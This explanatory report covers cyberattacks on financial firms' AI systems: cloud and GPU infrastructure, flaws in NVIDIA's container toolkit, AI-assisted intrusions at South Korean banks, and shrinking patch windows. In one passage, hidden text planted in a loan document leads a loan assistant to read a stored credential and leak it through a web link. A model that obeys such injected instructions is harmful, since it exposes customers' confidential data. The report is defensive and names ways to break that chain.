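# Cyberattacks on AI systems through their platforms and networks, with a focus on finance

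## What does a financial firm's AI system run on?

A bank's AI system consists of a trained model and the processors, operating systems, databases, network links, and open-source packages around it, along with the passwords and keys that connect them. An attacker who wants to take the bank's data, or to alter or stop the model's output, can go through any of these parts without knowing much about machine learning. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter it or take data from it. In finance, a large part of that surface belongs to third-party providers, the outside companies whose services a firm depends on. Banks rent the processors, download software that outside developers maintain, and often pay for access to a model that another company runs.

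Most financial firms now have AI systems that could be attacked. The latest official UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between 2024 and 2026, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. It also notes that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. In the euro area, more than 90% of the banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's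 *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) distinguishes two types of AI, classical machine learning and generative AI. Classical machine learning learns patterns from past cases with known outcomes and is used for tasks such as fraud scoring. Generative AI produces text or code with a large model, usually one that someone else has trained. In the report's worldwide survey, 73% of traditional financial institutions were at least piloting classical machine learning and 75% were at least piloting generative AI. Participation was voluntary, so keen adopters may be over-represented.

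The example here is an invented mid-sized bank with one system of each kind. Its loan assistant answers staff questions about loan documents, using a generative model that a cloud company hosts. Its fraud model scores card payments and runs on rented graphics processors (GPUs). These chips do the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks much faster than general-purpose processors.

### A question to the loan assistant

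A loan officer wants to know when a borrower next has to pass its interest-cover test, and the answer is somewhere in a long loan agreement. She types the question into a web application that the bank's developers wrote for staff only. Because she has logged in, the application holds a session token for her. This token is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves a person or program is allowed to use a system.

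The model has never processed this agreement, so the application must send the relevant passages with the question. It searches the document store, a database that holds the bank's loan files in short indexed passages, and retrieves the few that match best. The bank decides what goes into the store and who may read it. A cloud company runs the database and the disks, and other customers keep their data on the same equipment. Customers who share a provider's equipment or service are called tenants, and the technical separation that keeps one tenant or program from reading or changing another's data is called isolation. The application opens the store with its own credential, not the officer's. If that credential opens every loan file, only a check in the application's code keeps the officer from seeing a colleague's confidential deal.

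The question and passages then go to the AI gateway, software that passes a firm's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. With a gateway, the bank doesn't have to give provider keys to every development team, and it can cap spending or change provider in one place. All the bank's generative applications share the gateway, and their requests pass through it in readable form. This gives it a large blast radius, the term for how much an attacker can reach or damage after compromising one component. An intruder in the gateway gets the keys and the traffic of every application, while an intruder in the assistant's web program gets only the assistant's traffic.

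The request travels from the gateway to the model provider over the public internet or a private link. The bank and the provider each control their own end, and telecoms and cloud companies carry the traffic of many customers in between. Encryption hides the loan text and the provider key from these companies, but not the size and timing of each message. A side channel leaks information through timing, message sizes or other physical traces instead of through the data itself.

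The provider decrypts the request and passes it to an inference server, the software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. The server checks the bank's key, breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts the request in a queue. Idle GPUs are expensive, so inference servers commonly process several requests together, and on a shared service these may come from different companies. The provider controls this whole process, and the bank's passages are readable throughout.

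The inference server typically runs in a container, a packaged program that is isolated from others but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices. A flaw in the shared kernel can let a program in one container break into neighbouring containers. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and cloud companies often run containers inside virtual machines. Besides the request, the inference server's container may hold the provider's own credentials, such as those used to fetch the model from storage.

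The GPU's memory holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the intermediate results the GPU computes from the bank's text. The provider controls the GPU, which may process other customers' requests at the same time. Some providers keep the intermediate results for a while so that a later request that begins with the same text takes less computation.

The answer comes back token by token, and the exchange is recorded in several logs. The application records who asked what. The gateway records the full question, passages and answer for audit and cost control, and the provider may keep a copy for a period set by the contract. These records contain pieces of the loan agreement, and they are often open to more people than the loan files are, such as developers looking for a fault or an outside monitoring company. If logging is set up carelessly, the logs can also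 contain keys.

### A payment through the fraud model

At two in the morning, someone tries to pay an electronics shop £480 with a customer's card, in a country where she has never used it. Before approving the payment, the payment system gets a score between 0 and 1 from the fraud model, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.9. The model is a neural network the bank trained on its own payment history. It runs in a virtual machine the bank rents from a GPU company, and the bank does far more of the work itself here.

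| Step | Who controls it | Data and credentials there | Who else shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The bank's payments team | Card reference, amount, merchant; a key for the scoring service | The bank's other payment channels |
| Gateway | The bank, which uses a plain internal router: there is no outside model provider to pay | Payment details; internal certificates | Other internal services |
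| Network | The bank sets the access rules; the GPU company owns the equipment | Encrypted payment details | Other tenants |
| Inference server | The bank installs and updates it; outside developers write it | Payment details, scores | The bank's other models |
| Container | The bank builds it and runs the virtual machine around it | Tokens for the customer history and for the model files | The bank's other containers |
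| GPU | The GPU company owns it; the bank chooses what runs on it | Model weights, payment details | Possibly other tenants, if the company divides one GPU among several |
| Document store (here, customer history) | The bank, on the cloud company's equipment | Past payments of every customer; database passwords | The bank's analysts; other tenants of the cloud company |
| Log | The bank | Inputs, scores, final decisions | Fraud investigators and the program that retrains the model |

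A bank that runs its own inference server, which is open-source software, has to keep track of newly found flaws and test and install the fixes. A CVE is a public identifier for a known software flaw, and the CVSS base score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A high base score does not show whether an outsider can reach the bank's own server, which is usually what the bank needs to know first.

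The container holds much more than the bank's own code. Its developers started with a ready-made operating-system image and added a machine-learning framework, GPU libraries and many smaller packages, each of which may bring in others. A program's software supply chain consists of the components, tools and distribution services used to build it. Someone who tampers with one component may get code into the bank without attacking the bank itself.

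The container also needs one token to look up the customer's history and another to load the model file. An intruder who gets into the container can use both tokens to reach the database and the storage system. This spread from the first machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. How far it goes depends largely on what the bank allowed those tokens to do. The fraud model would work equally well with an administrator's password or a token that can only read the last ninety days of one table, but the token would give an intruder much less access.

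### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security work has three customary aims, and the example bank could fail at each of them.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. It can fail even when the model and the document store work perfectly. For example, a thief could steal a password from the company that monitors the bank's gateway logs, use it to read in the logs that a listed borrower is about to breach its loan terms, and sell the borrower's shares short.

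Integrity means that data and programs stay as their owners intended. For example, an intruder with write access to the model storage could replace the fraud model's file with one that gives low fraud scores to payments at a single merchant. All other payments would score as before, so the bank's overall accuracy would barely change. The false scores would also enter the log, and if the bank carelessly used that log for retraining, the next version of the model might also learn to score that merchant's payments too low.

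Availability means that systems work when people need them, and an attack on it can be much cruder. An attacker with a stolen cloud password could delete the GPU machines on a Friday evening. The payment system would then receive no fraud scores, and the bank would have to either decline payments from good customers or approve payments unchecked and risk fraud losses.

The aims are not equally important in the two systems. The bank can do without the loan assistant for a day, but it cannot take back a leaked loan file. For the fraud model, an hour's outage or a quiet change to the weights would probably do more harm than someone reading a few scores. A proportionate defence, one whose cost and strictness match the likelihood and harm of the attack, would therefore differ between the two. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*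 that writing on third-party AI in finance tends to focus on outages and has less on outputs that someone has altered. The complaint seems fair for systems like the fraud model, because a bank notices when the scores stop but may not notice when they are wrong.

### Three ways of obtaining AI

Yao and colleagues sort financial firms' arrangements into three patterns, which differ mainly in how much the firm can look at.

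A firm can host the model itself and use third-party software to serve it. The fraud model is one example, and an open model such as Llama or Qwen that a bank downloads and runs would be another. The bank can inspect the model file, the settings, the network traffic and its own logs. It can also read the source code of an open-source inference server, though in practice nobody reads all of it. Yao and colleagues observe that such a bank controls the weights, but code installed through a package manager performs the sampling step, in which the server picks each next token from the model's probabilities. The bank also can't inspect the GPU company's host software or the chip's internal software, and a downloaded model seldom comes with its full training data.

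A cloud inference service, such as Azure OpenAI, AWS Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, supplies the model's answers on request. The loan assistant uses one. The bank can see its own requests, answers, bills and account activity, and can ask for auditors' reports. It cannot check for itself which software version handled a request or which other tenants were on the machine. Yao and colleagues say the customer has no visibility into the serving software at all, which is right about the running system but slightly too strong about the whole arrangement, given the records and reports available to the bank.

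The remaining option is a specialised provider's interface. The bank might subscribe to a service that returns credit summaries of companies, built on a financial model that only the provider operates. The bank cannot see how the service produces its answers. Unless the contract requires disclosure, the bank may not even learn whose cloud or underlying model the provider uses, and two subscriptions that look independent could depend on the same cloud or model.

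Firms rely more on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. According to Lewis Silkin, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026 and 53% of those that the firms rated as highly material. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the third-party share of use cases at a third. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems in 2026, so the 53% figure mostly describes a few large firms and may not fit a mid-sized bank. The figure may also understate dependence if firms count a model like the example bank's fraud scorer as their own, even though it runs on rented GPUs and uses code written by others. Firms that depend on the same provider or component can fail together, which supervisors call concentration risk.

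In the same survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed internally, while 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500. A contract can require a provider to report a breach and pay for it, but it doesn't give the bank a way to detect the breach on its own.

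### Who has to secure what

How cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security depends on the service. The provider is always responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the isolation between tenants. If the bank rents a virtual machine with a GPU, as it does for the fraud model, it is responsible for everything from the machine's operating system upwards, including updates, the container, the inference server and the rules about who may connect. If it uses a cloud inference service, the provider takes over those layers too. The bank is still responsible for its accounts and keys, the choice of what to send, its own application and gateway, and any settings the provider offers, such as how long to retain logs.

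However a bank and its provider divide responsibility for security, the bank must protect its own access keys. If a developer at the bank pastes a provider key into a public code repository, anyone who finds it can use it, because the provider's servers check only that the key is valid. Problems also arise where the two parties' responsibilities meet. A GPU company may patch its host software promptly while the bank's virtual machine keeps running an old driver because the bank assumed the rental included driver updates. And if the bank leaves an inference server open to the internet without a password, the provider regards the server as working the way the customer configured it.

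This division covers tasks, not who answers to the regulator. The FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators put the main responsibility on the regulated institution. Only 18% of financial firms agreed, and 35% of firms preferred to decide case by case. The question covered AI in general rather than security, but a bank that expects its supplier to share the blame for a breach should probably check whether its supervisor agrees and whether its contract provides for this.

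### When the attack comes through the model's inputs

All the failures described so far began in the systems that the model runs on, with a stolen password, a swapped file or deleted machines. Other attacks leave those systems intact and give the model deceptive inputs. For example, a fraudster who learns that the model rates large night-time payments as risky can split one purchase into several small daytime ones. The model's score is then wrong even though every server is working as its owner intended.

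In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) catalogue seventeen kinds of attack on financial AI, including false training data, altered transaction records, hidden instructions to language models, and faked faces in identity checks. They conclude that the threats to financial AI are fundamentally algorithmic, and that attackers exploit how models learn and infer rather than bugs in the implementation. Their evidence cannot support that comparison because they excluded studies of conventional cybersecurity that had no learning component, so attacks on servers, keys and containers were unlikely to be counted.

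An attacker can also combine the two families. Suppose the example bank gives its loan assistant a tool that opens files on the application's server, so that officers can ask about spreadsheets they have uploaded. A dishonest borrower submits a loan document containing invisible text. Zeng and colleagues describe such invisible characters, which get past filters and can lead a language model to disclose information or carry out privileged actions. The document goes into the store. Weeks later an officer asks an ordinary question, the search returns the passage with the hidden text, and the model treats that text as an instruction. It uses the file tool to open the application's settings, finds the credential for the document store, and puts it into a web link in the answer. The officer's browser loads the link, which sends the credential to the borrower's server. If the store accepts connections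 from outside the bank's network, the borrower can then log in and copy every other customer's loan files without having to deceive the model again.

The bank could have broken this chain in several places. It could have confined the tool to the folder of uploaded files, kept the credential in a vault that the tool cannot open, or stopped the application from displaying links to unknown addresses. None of these measures requires a model that resists hidden instructions, which matters because a bank that buys its model as a service cannot retrain it. Limiting the assistant's independence would have helped less, because the assistant already had no authority to decide anything, and the attack relied on its access to a file it should not have been able to read. Of the firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can take steps of their own with tools, and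 only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, but limited autonomy does not by itself prevent this kind of attack.

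## Who attacks these systems, what for, and how fast?

The dishonest borrower in the last example wanted other customers' loan files. Someone who breaks into a bank's AI systems might instead want credentials that open other systems, computing power that someone else pays for, a model that gives wrong answers, or an outage that the bank will pay to end. Attacks with some of these aims have documented victims in finance, others have victims elsewhere, and a few remain possibilities.

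### What an intruder can gain

Criminals who want to sell customer data are the most likely to steal it, and such thefts are well documented. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an intrusion at South Korea's Shinhan Bank in autumn 2026 exposed the names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. A fraudster who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as a lender. South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers about phishing and loan scams, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Spies also want financial data, and CrowdStrike (2026), a US company that sells security software and investigates break-ins, reported growing espionage against financial firms by groups it links to China. The loan assistant's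 document store and gateway logs hold the same kind of records, so the same thieves would have reason to steal them.

Attackers usually steal credentials as a step towards something else, and groups linked to North Korea have used them that way in finance. CFOtech Asia reports CrowdStrike's account of a case from late 2024, in which a group that CrowdStrike calls Golden Chollima used a recruitment fraud to deliver malicious Python packages to a European fintech company. The intruders moved into the company's cloud account, reached the settings that control access permissions, and diverted cryptocurrency to their own wallets. Developers write most machine-learning code in Python, so the people who maintain a bank's fraud model routinely install Python packages.

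Attackers have also targeted AI software directly. CIOL's *CrowdStrike: AI-Powered Adversaries Target Autonomous AI Agents* reports that in 2025 CrowdStrike saw several groups exploit flaws in tools for building AI agents. The groups gained access without logging in, collected credentials and installed malware. This finding isn't specific to banks. It is also unclear how much AI systems contribute to the largest thefts. CrowdStrike estimates that North Korea-linked groups stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, according to Salivio's *North Korea-linked hackers stole USD $2.02 billion* (2026), but the total doesn't separate out thefts that involved AI.

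Criminals who want free computing are less selective about their targets. An intruder who controls a GPU can mine cryptocurrency on it, run their own model or sell the time to others. A stolen key for a model provider is similarly valuable, because the thief can make requests that the bank pays for. Criminals have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud machines for years. Such theft is possible on a bank's own GPUs but may not have been documented, though a bank would have little reason to publicise an inflated cloud bill.

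A fraud ring might want to distort a system's output to get its payments approved, perhaps with an employee's help. Public evidence is thinnest for this kind of attack, which researchers have shown is possible but which has few confirmed cases at banks. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes two AI-driven intrusions at length, and in both the intruder sought data. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because banks can't report tampering they haven't noticed.

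Ransomware gangs specialise in outages. They encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. CrowdStrike reported growing ransomware pressure on financial firms, and some of the intruders who exploited agent-building tools installed ransomware. One gang, Scattered Spider, went from entry to encryption in under 24 hours, according to CIOL. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the likely attackers are organised criminals and state-linked groups that want money. The paper is from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. Ransomware in finance is well documented, but a gang that singles out a bank's fraud model is still hypothetical.

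### What a day without the fraud model would cost

How much a gang could demand depends on how badly the bank needs its model back. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent, at $200 each. That makes 1,000 fraudulent payments worth $200,000. Suppose the model stops 70% of them and never blocks an honest payment. Then $60,000 of fraud gets through on a normal day.

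If the model goes down and payments continue unscreened for a day, all $200,000 of fraud gets through, $140,000 more than usual. If the bank blocks all payments, no fraud gets through, but 999,000 honest payments fail. Blocking prevents about 20 cents of fraud for each honest payment refused. A failed payment almost certainly costs the bank and its customers more than that on average, because people can't buy food or fuel, so the bank should probably let the payments through. A gang that made the same calculation wouldn't expect a one-day outage to bring in millions.

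If fraudsters hear that screening is down and send ten times as many payments, about $2 million of fraud gets through. A bank can reduce the damage with simple backup rules, such as a limit on foreign payments at night. If those rules stop 40% of the usual fraud, the extra loss falls from $140,000 to $60,000.

An unnoticed change to the scores may be worse than either kind of outage, because the bank keeps relying on the altered scores. Suppose an intruder alters the model so that it stops 65% of the fraud instead of 70%. Another 50 fraudulent payments get through each day, and the bank loses another $10,000. After two weeks the added loss equals that of the unscreened day, and after a year it reaches $3.65 million. The bank learns about many frauds only when customers complain, and it then has to work out whether someone tampered with the model or fraud simply rose as it sometimes does.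 The intruder can also choose which payments pass, and those could be much larger than $200.

Even after finding the change, the bank has to work out when it began before it can trust any backup copy of the model or any past score. A modest change is more dangerous than a large one, because staff would probably notice a drop from 70% to 20% within days.

### How much time defenders have left

Defenders need to fix a flaw before someone uses it and, if someone does break in, find the intruder before the intruder spreads. AI seems to be shortening the time they have for both.

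In the past, several delays protected banks that were slow to install fixes. Someone who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker first and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it. Even then, the published account often describes only a theoretical attack. Turning that into an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, used to take skilled people a long time.

A patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and infer the flaw from what changed. The ESRB says that current models can do this consistently and very quickly, and that the time firms have for patching has shrunk from weeks to hours. For example, suppose the developers of the fraud model's inference server release a fix on Monday morning, and the bank's rules require three days of testing. If an attacker uses a model to produce a working exploit by Monday evening,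 the bank's server is open to attack until Thursday. The ESRB bases its warning on the models' reported capabilities and acknowledges that there is little data on their real-world use.

Data on real attacks also show attackers moving faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a June note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows that the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first confirmed attack using it has shortened markedly in recent years. Attackers also now use a larger share of exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure. The data come from a tracking site, Zerodayclock, and leave out flaws with no known attacks. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, recent years will look faster than they really are, because the slowest first attacks on recently disclosed flaws haven't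 happened yet. Crisanto and colleagues go further than the ESRB and say the window has narrowed from weeks to minutes, but they don't give a measured average to support this.

The key measure of an intruder's speed after a break-in is breakout time, the time between first entry and the start of lateral movement to other machines. Adrian and colleagues report that the average has fallen to 29 minutes, and that in extreme cases intruders spread within seconds. The average comes from CrowdStrike and, according to Crisanto and colleagues, covers criminal intrusions in 2025. It excludes intrusions that defenders stopped at the first machine, because those have no breakout time.

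The two papers also disagree about how much breakout time fell. Adrian and colleagues call it a 65% reduction, while Crisanto and colleagues call it a 65% increase in speed. The first claim implies a previous average of about 83 minutes and the second about 48, so at least one is wrong. The change in breakout time also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. In the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected, the intruders used authorised routes and no malware, and someone with a valid password can move quickly without AI.

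Many of the other figures in this debate also come from companies that sell security or AI products. Crisanto and colleagues cite all of those in the table except the 43% rise, which comes from CrowdStrike's report on financial firms.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 89% rise from 2024 to 2025 | CrowdStrike, a security vendor | Attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made the difference |
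| 43% rise over two years | CrowdStrike | Intrusions at financial firms in which a person controlled the attack live |
| 31% of breaches, against 13% for misused credentials | Verizon Business, which sells telecoms and security services | Breaches that began with an exploited software flaw |
| 26% in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier | Verizon Business | Share of critical flaws, as defined by the US cybersecurity agency, that organisations fully fixed |
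| 56%, up from 33% in the previous six months | Anthropic, an AI developer | Share of medium- and high-risk actors among those it banned for malicious cyber activity |
| Doubling about every 4.7 months | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete reliably |

The AI Security Institute, which sells neither security products nor models, has tested more directly what a model can do on its own. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, a task that would take a human expert roughly 14 to 20 hours. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the exercise on average, according to the ESRB. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from general release, completed all of it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did so in three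 of ten.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no strong penalties for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to small, poorly defended companies than to a well-guarded bank. However, agents in an OpenAI test broke into a real company, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, in July 2026.

### The intrusions at South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to break into several South Korean financial firms and steal data. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 7 October 2026) links the attacks to one internet address. The server at that address and a second server, in Hong Kong, had publicly accessible folders containing the attacker's instructions to AI tools and records of the sessions.

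The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that a Chinese security engineer published it in 2026. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones. In this campaign it ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model, and the attacker used two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Coker reports that the attacker used ARTEX to find flaws and break into particular services, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that sell Korean data.

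The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers used to check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a mobile system for employees' work. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) interviewed Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team. Asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." That included finding flaws in websites and carrying out SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. But he also said the attacks succeeded because these supporting systems had poor security, and that a bank that tests only its central banking system leaves the others exposed. None of these accounts describes a break-in to a bank's own AI system, but the example bank's loan assistant is a similar target because it is also a supporting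 application with access to loan data.

CrowdStrike is only moderately confident about who ran the campaign and has not tied it to any named group. It described the attacker as "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). It based this on the Chinese origin of ARTEX and the Chinese-language prompts. The prompts are probably stronger evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX.

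In one session the attacker asked for a CV and supplied personal details. CrowdStrike thinks these are probably the attacker's own but cannot be certain, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The details are inconsistent, because the person first gave a birth date that would make them 19 and later gave their age as 26. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. As of 8 October, the police were still considering whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

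The scale is uncertain too. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 people affected, more than Shinhan, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. By 22 October regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, according to Moon. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations its attacker reached, so it would be a mistake to blame one person for all 16.

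Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* also reports that the files don't show how much of the work the AI did unsupervised. Meyers's "All of it" is therefore his own judgement, and his company sells defences against such attacks. Another case supports his point about weak security. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the firm Gambit Security, write that standard controls such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the flaws. In both cases AI seems to have let one attacker do more, but the weaknesses were familiar.

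### Why attackers may gain first

Defenders can use the same models. Adrian and colleagues list uses including spotting abnormal behaviour, sorting alerts, isolating compromised machines and scanning code for flaws before an attacker does. Some of this already works. The internet company Cloudflare reportedly found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, around 400 of them serious. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events from an intrusion into its systems, which took hours instead of days. A bank also has an advantage over an outside attacker because it can give a model its own source code and logs.

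The ESRB nevertheless expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, mainly because defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. A bank has to keep its systems running and follow rules on testing changes, while an attacker has no such duties and needs only one flaw that works. The bank often also has to wait for a vendor, or for open-source developers who can't keep up with the number of flaws, and some of its old systems may be hard to secure at all.

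Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It also said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Some were presumably unpatched because they had been found recently.

A flood of new flaws also undermines how banks decide what to fix. They normally rank flaws by severity and likely harm, fix the worst and leave the rest for later. The ESRB points out that a model can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so banks may be underrating the flaws they leave for later. Rushing out fixes is also risky. The ESRB cites CrowdStrike's July 2024 failure, in which a faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone.

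*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a BIS bulletin, concludes that cost may also favour attackers, but that the medium-term outcome depends on economic incentives, who has access to the best tools, and who has the computing power to run them. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 for a full attack with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with DeepSeek. The South Korean attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, so keeping Mythos from the public would not have prevented those intrusions. Smaller banks are at a particular disadvantage because some defensive costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, don't shrink with the size of the bank.

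The ESRB expects the defensive uses of these models to outweigh the offensive ones in the long term, as it says happened with earlier technologies. This forecast is less well supported than its short-term one, which is based on constraints that banks have today. The long-term forecast is based on an analogy, and it also assumes that banks will learn to install fixes about as fast as models find flaws, since a bank that still needs three days to test a patch would gain little from a better scanner.

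## Can one customer of a shared platform break into another's workload?

A bank that installs every fix within hours may still share a computer with a company it doesn't know, and it depends on the provider to keep the two apart. Researchers have broken the isolation between tenants on several AI platforms. In the best-documented cases, they did so through one piece of software that connects containers to GPUs.

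The danger depends on what a platform lets its other customers run. Customers of the cloud service behind the example bank's loan assistant can send text to a model but can't run their own programs on the provider's machines, so an attacker among them would first need a flaw that let them do so. On a platform that runs containers or models uploaded by customers, an attacker can already run code on those machines. The danger at the GPU company that hosts the fraud model is somewhere in between, because its tenants can run whatever they like, but each has a separate virtual machine.

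### How a container gets a GPU

To use an Nvidia GPU, a program in a container needs access to the device and to libraries (ready-made code) that match the host's GPU driver. Developers who build a container image, the file from which a container starts, don't know which driver the host will have, so they usually leave these libraries out. The host adds them when the container starts.

On most platforms, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. According to Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google owns, the toolkit adds a step called a hook to the start-up instructions when someone starts a container. The standard container software begins to build the isolated environment, then pauses to run the hook, which attaches the GPU's device files and libraries to the container's file system. The container software then finishes setting the security limits and starts the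 program inside.

The hook needs high privileges because it gives containers access to the host's devices. It also works on files supplied by the container's creator, and does so before some of the container's restrictions take effect. A mistake in the hook can therefore give the container's creator the powers of the host's administrator, who can read the files and memory of every other container on the machine, including any that belong to other companies.

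### Four flaws in under two years

Wiz reported the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-0132, to Nvidia on 1 September 2024. The toolkit sometimes has to make a library in one folder of the container appear in another. It checked that every path stayed inside the container, then attached the files one after another. An attacker could build an image in which attaching the first item changed what the second path led to. The second path had passed the check as an ordinary file, but was a link to the host's entire file system by the time the toolkit used it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

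At first, the attacker could only read the host's files. But a Linux socket, which programs use to send each other commands, still accepts messages on a read-only file system. The attacker could use the socket of the host's container software to start a new container with full privileges and take over the machine.

Nvidia released a fix on 26 September 2024, but it was incomplete. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) reports a way around it that affected every version up to 1.17.3. A bank that had installed the September fix was therefore still exposed until it installed a second one in 2025.

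Exploiting the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, did not depend on timing. Linux programs start with a list of named settings, and a container image can supply its own, which should affect only the programs inside the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks used the image's settings even though it ran on the host with full privileges. One standard setting makes a program load an extra library as it starts. Because the hook started in the container's folder, it could load a library the attacker had put there and run the attacker's code as the host's administrator. Wiz needed only three lines of build instructions to make such an image.

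A fourth flaw, another time-of-check to time-of-use error, became public on 1 July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators have to update. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the fix for Amazon's version of Linux to 20 July, nineteen days later. More flaws may follow. Several people reported container escapes between March and May 2026 on huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a page where researchers submit flaws for a reward. The site marks these reports as duplicates or still pending, so they may describe known flaws or turn out to be wrong.

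| Flaw | Published | CVSS | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in | GPU Operator versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | Up to 24.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Up to 24.9.1 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 |

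The GPU Operator in the last column is a separate Nvidia program that automatically installs the toolkit on clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together, so a firm may have the toolkit without anyone having chosen to install it. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the Operator as affected by the July 2025 flaw, but Nvidia's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists that version as the fix.

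The bulletin also shows why a workaround for one flaw may not help with the next. The 2024 flaw did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface, a different way of giving containers access to devices. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the July 2025 flaw affected only systems that used that interface.

A bank deciding how urgently to update should look first at where its container images come from. Wiz says it makes no difference whether the host is reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. If the fraud model's machine runs only images the bank built from components it trusts, an outsider must first get code into one of those images. A research team that tries out public images on a GPU machine is in much more danger, even if that machine is behind a firewall.

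### What the 37% figure counts

When Wiz published the third flaw, it said that 37% of cloud environments were affected, according to The Hacker News. The article doesn't give Wiz's counting method. Wiz sells software that scans customers' cloud accounts for vulnerable programs, so the figure is probably the share of scanned accounts with at least one affected copy of the toolkit. If so, it would include companies that run only their own containers on their own machines, where no other tenant could have used the flaw, and it wouldn't show how many machines were affected in each account. The figure also doesn't measure how many environments attackers had entered.

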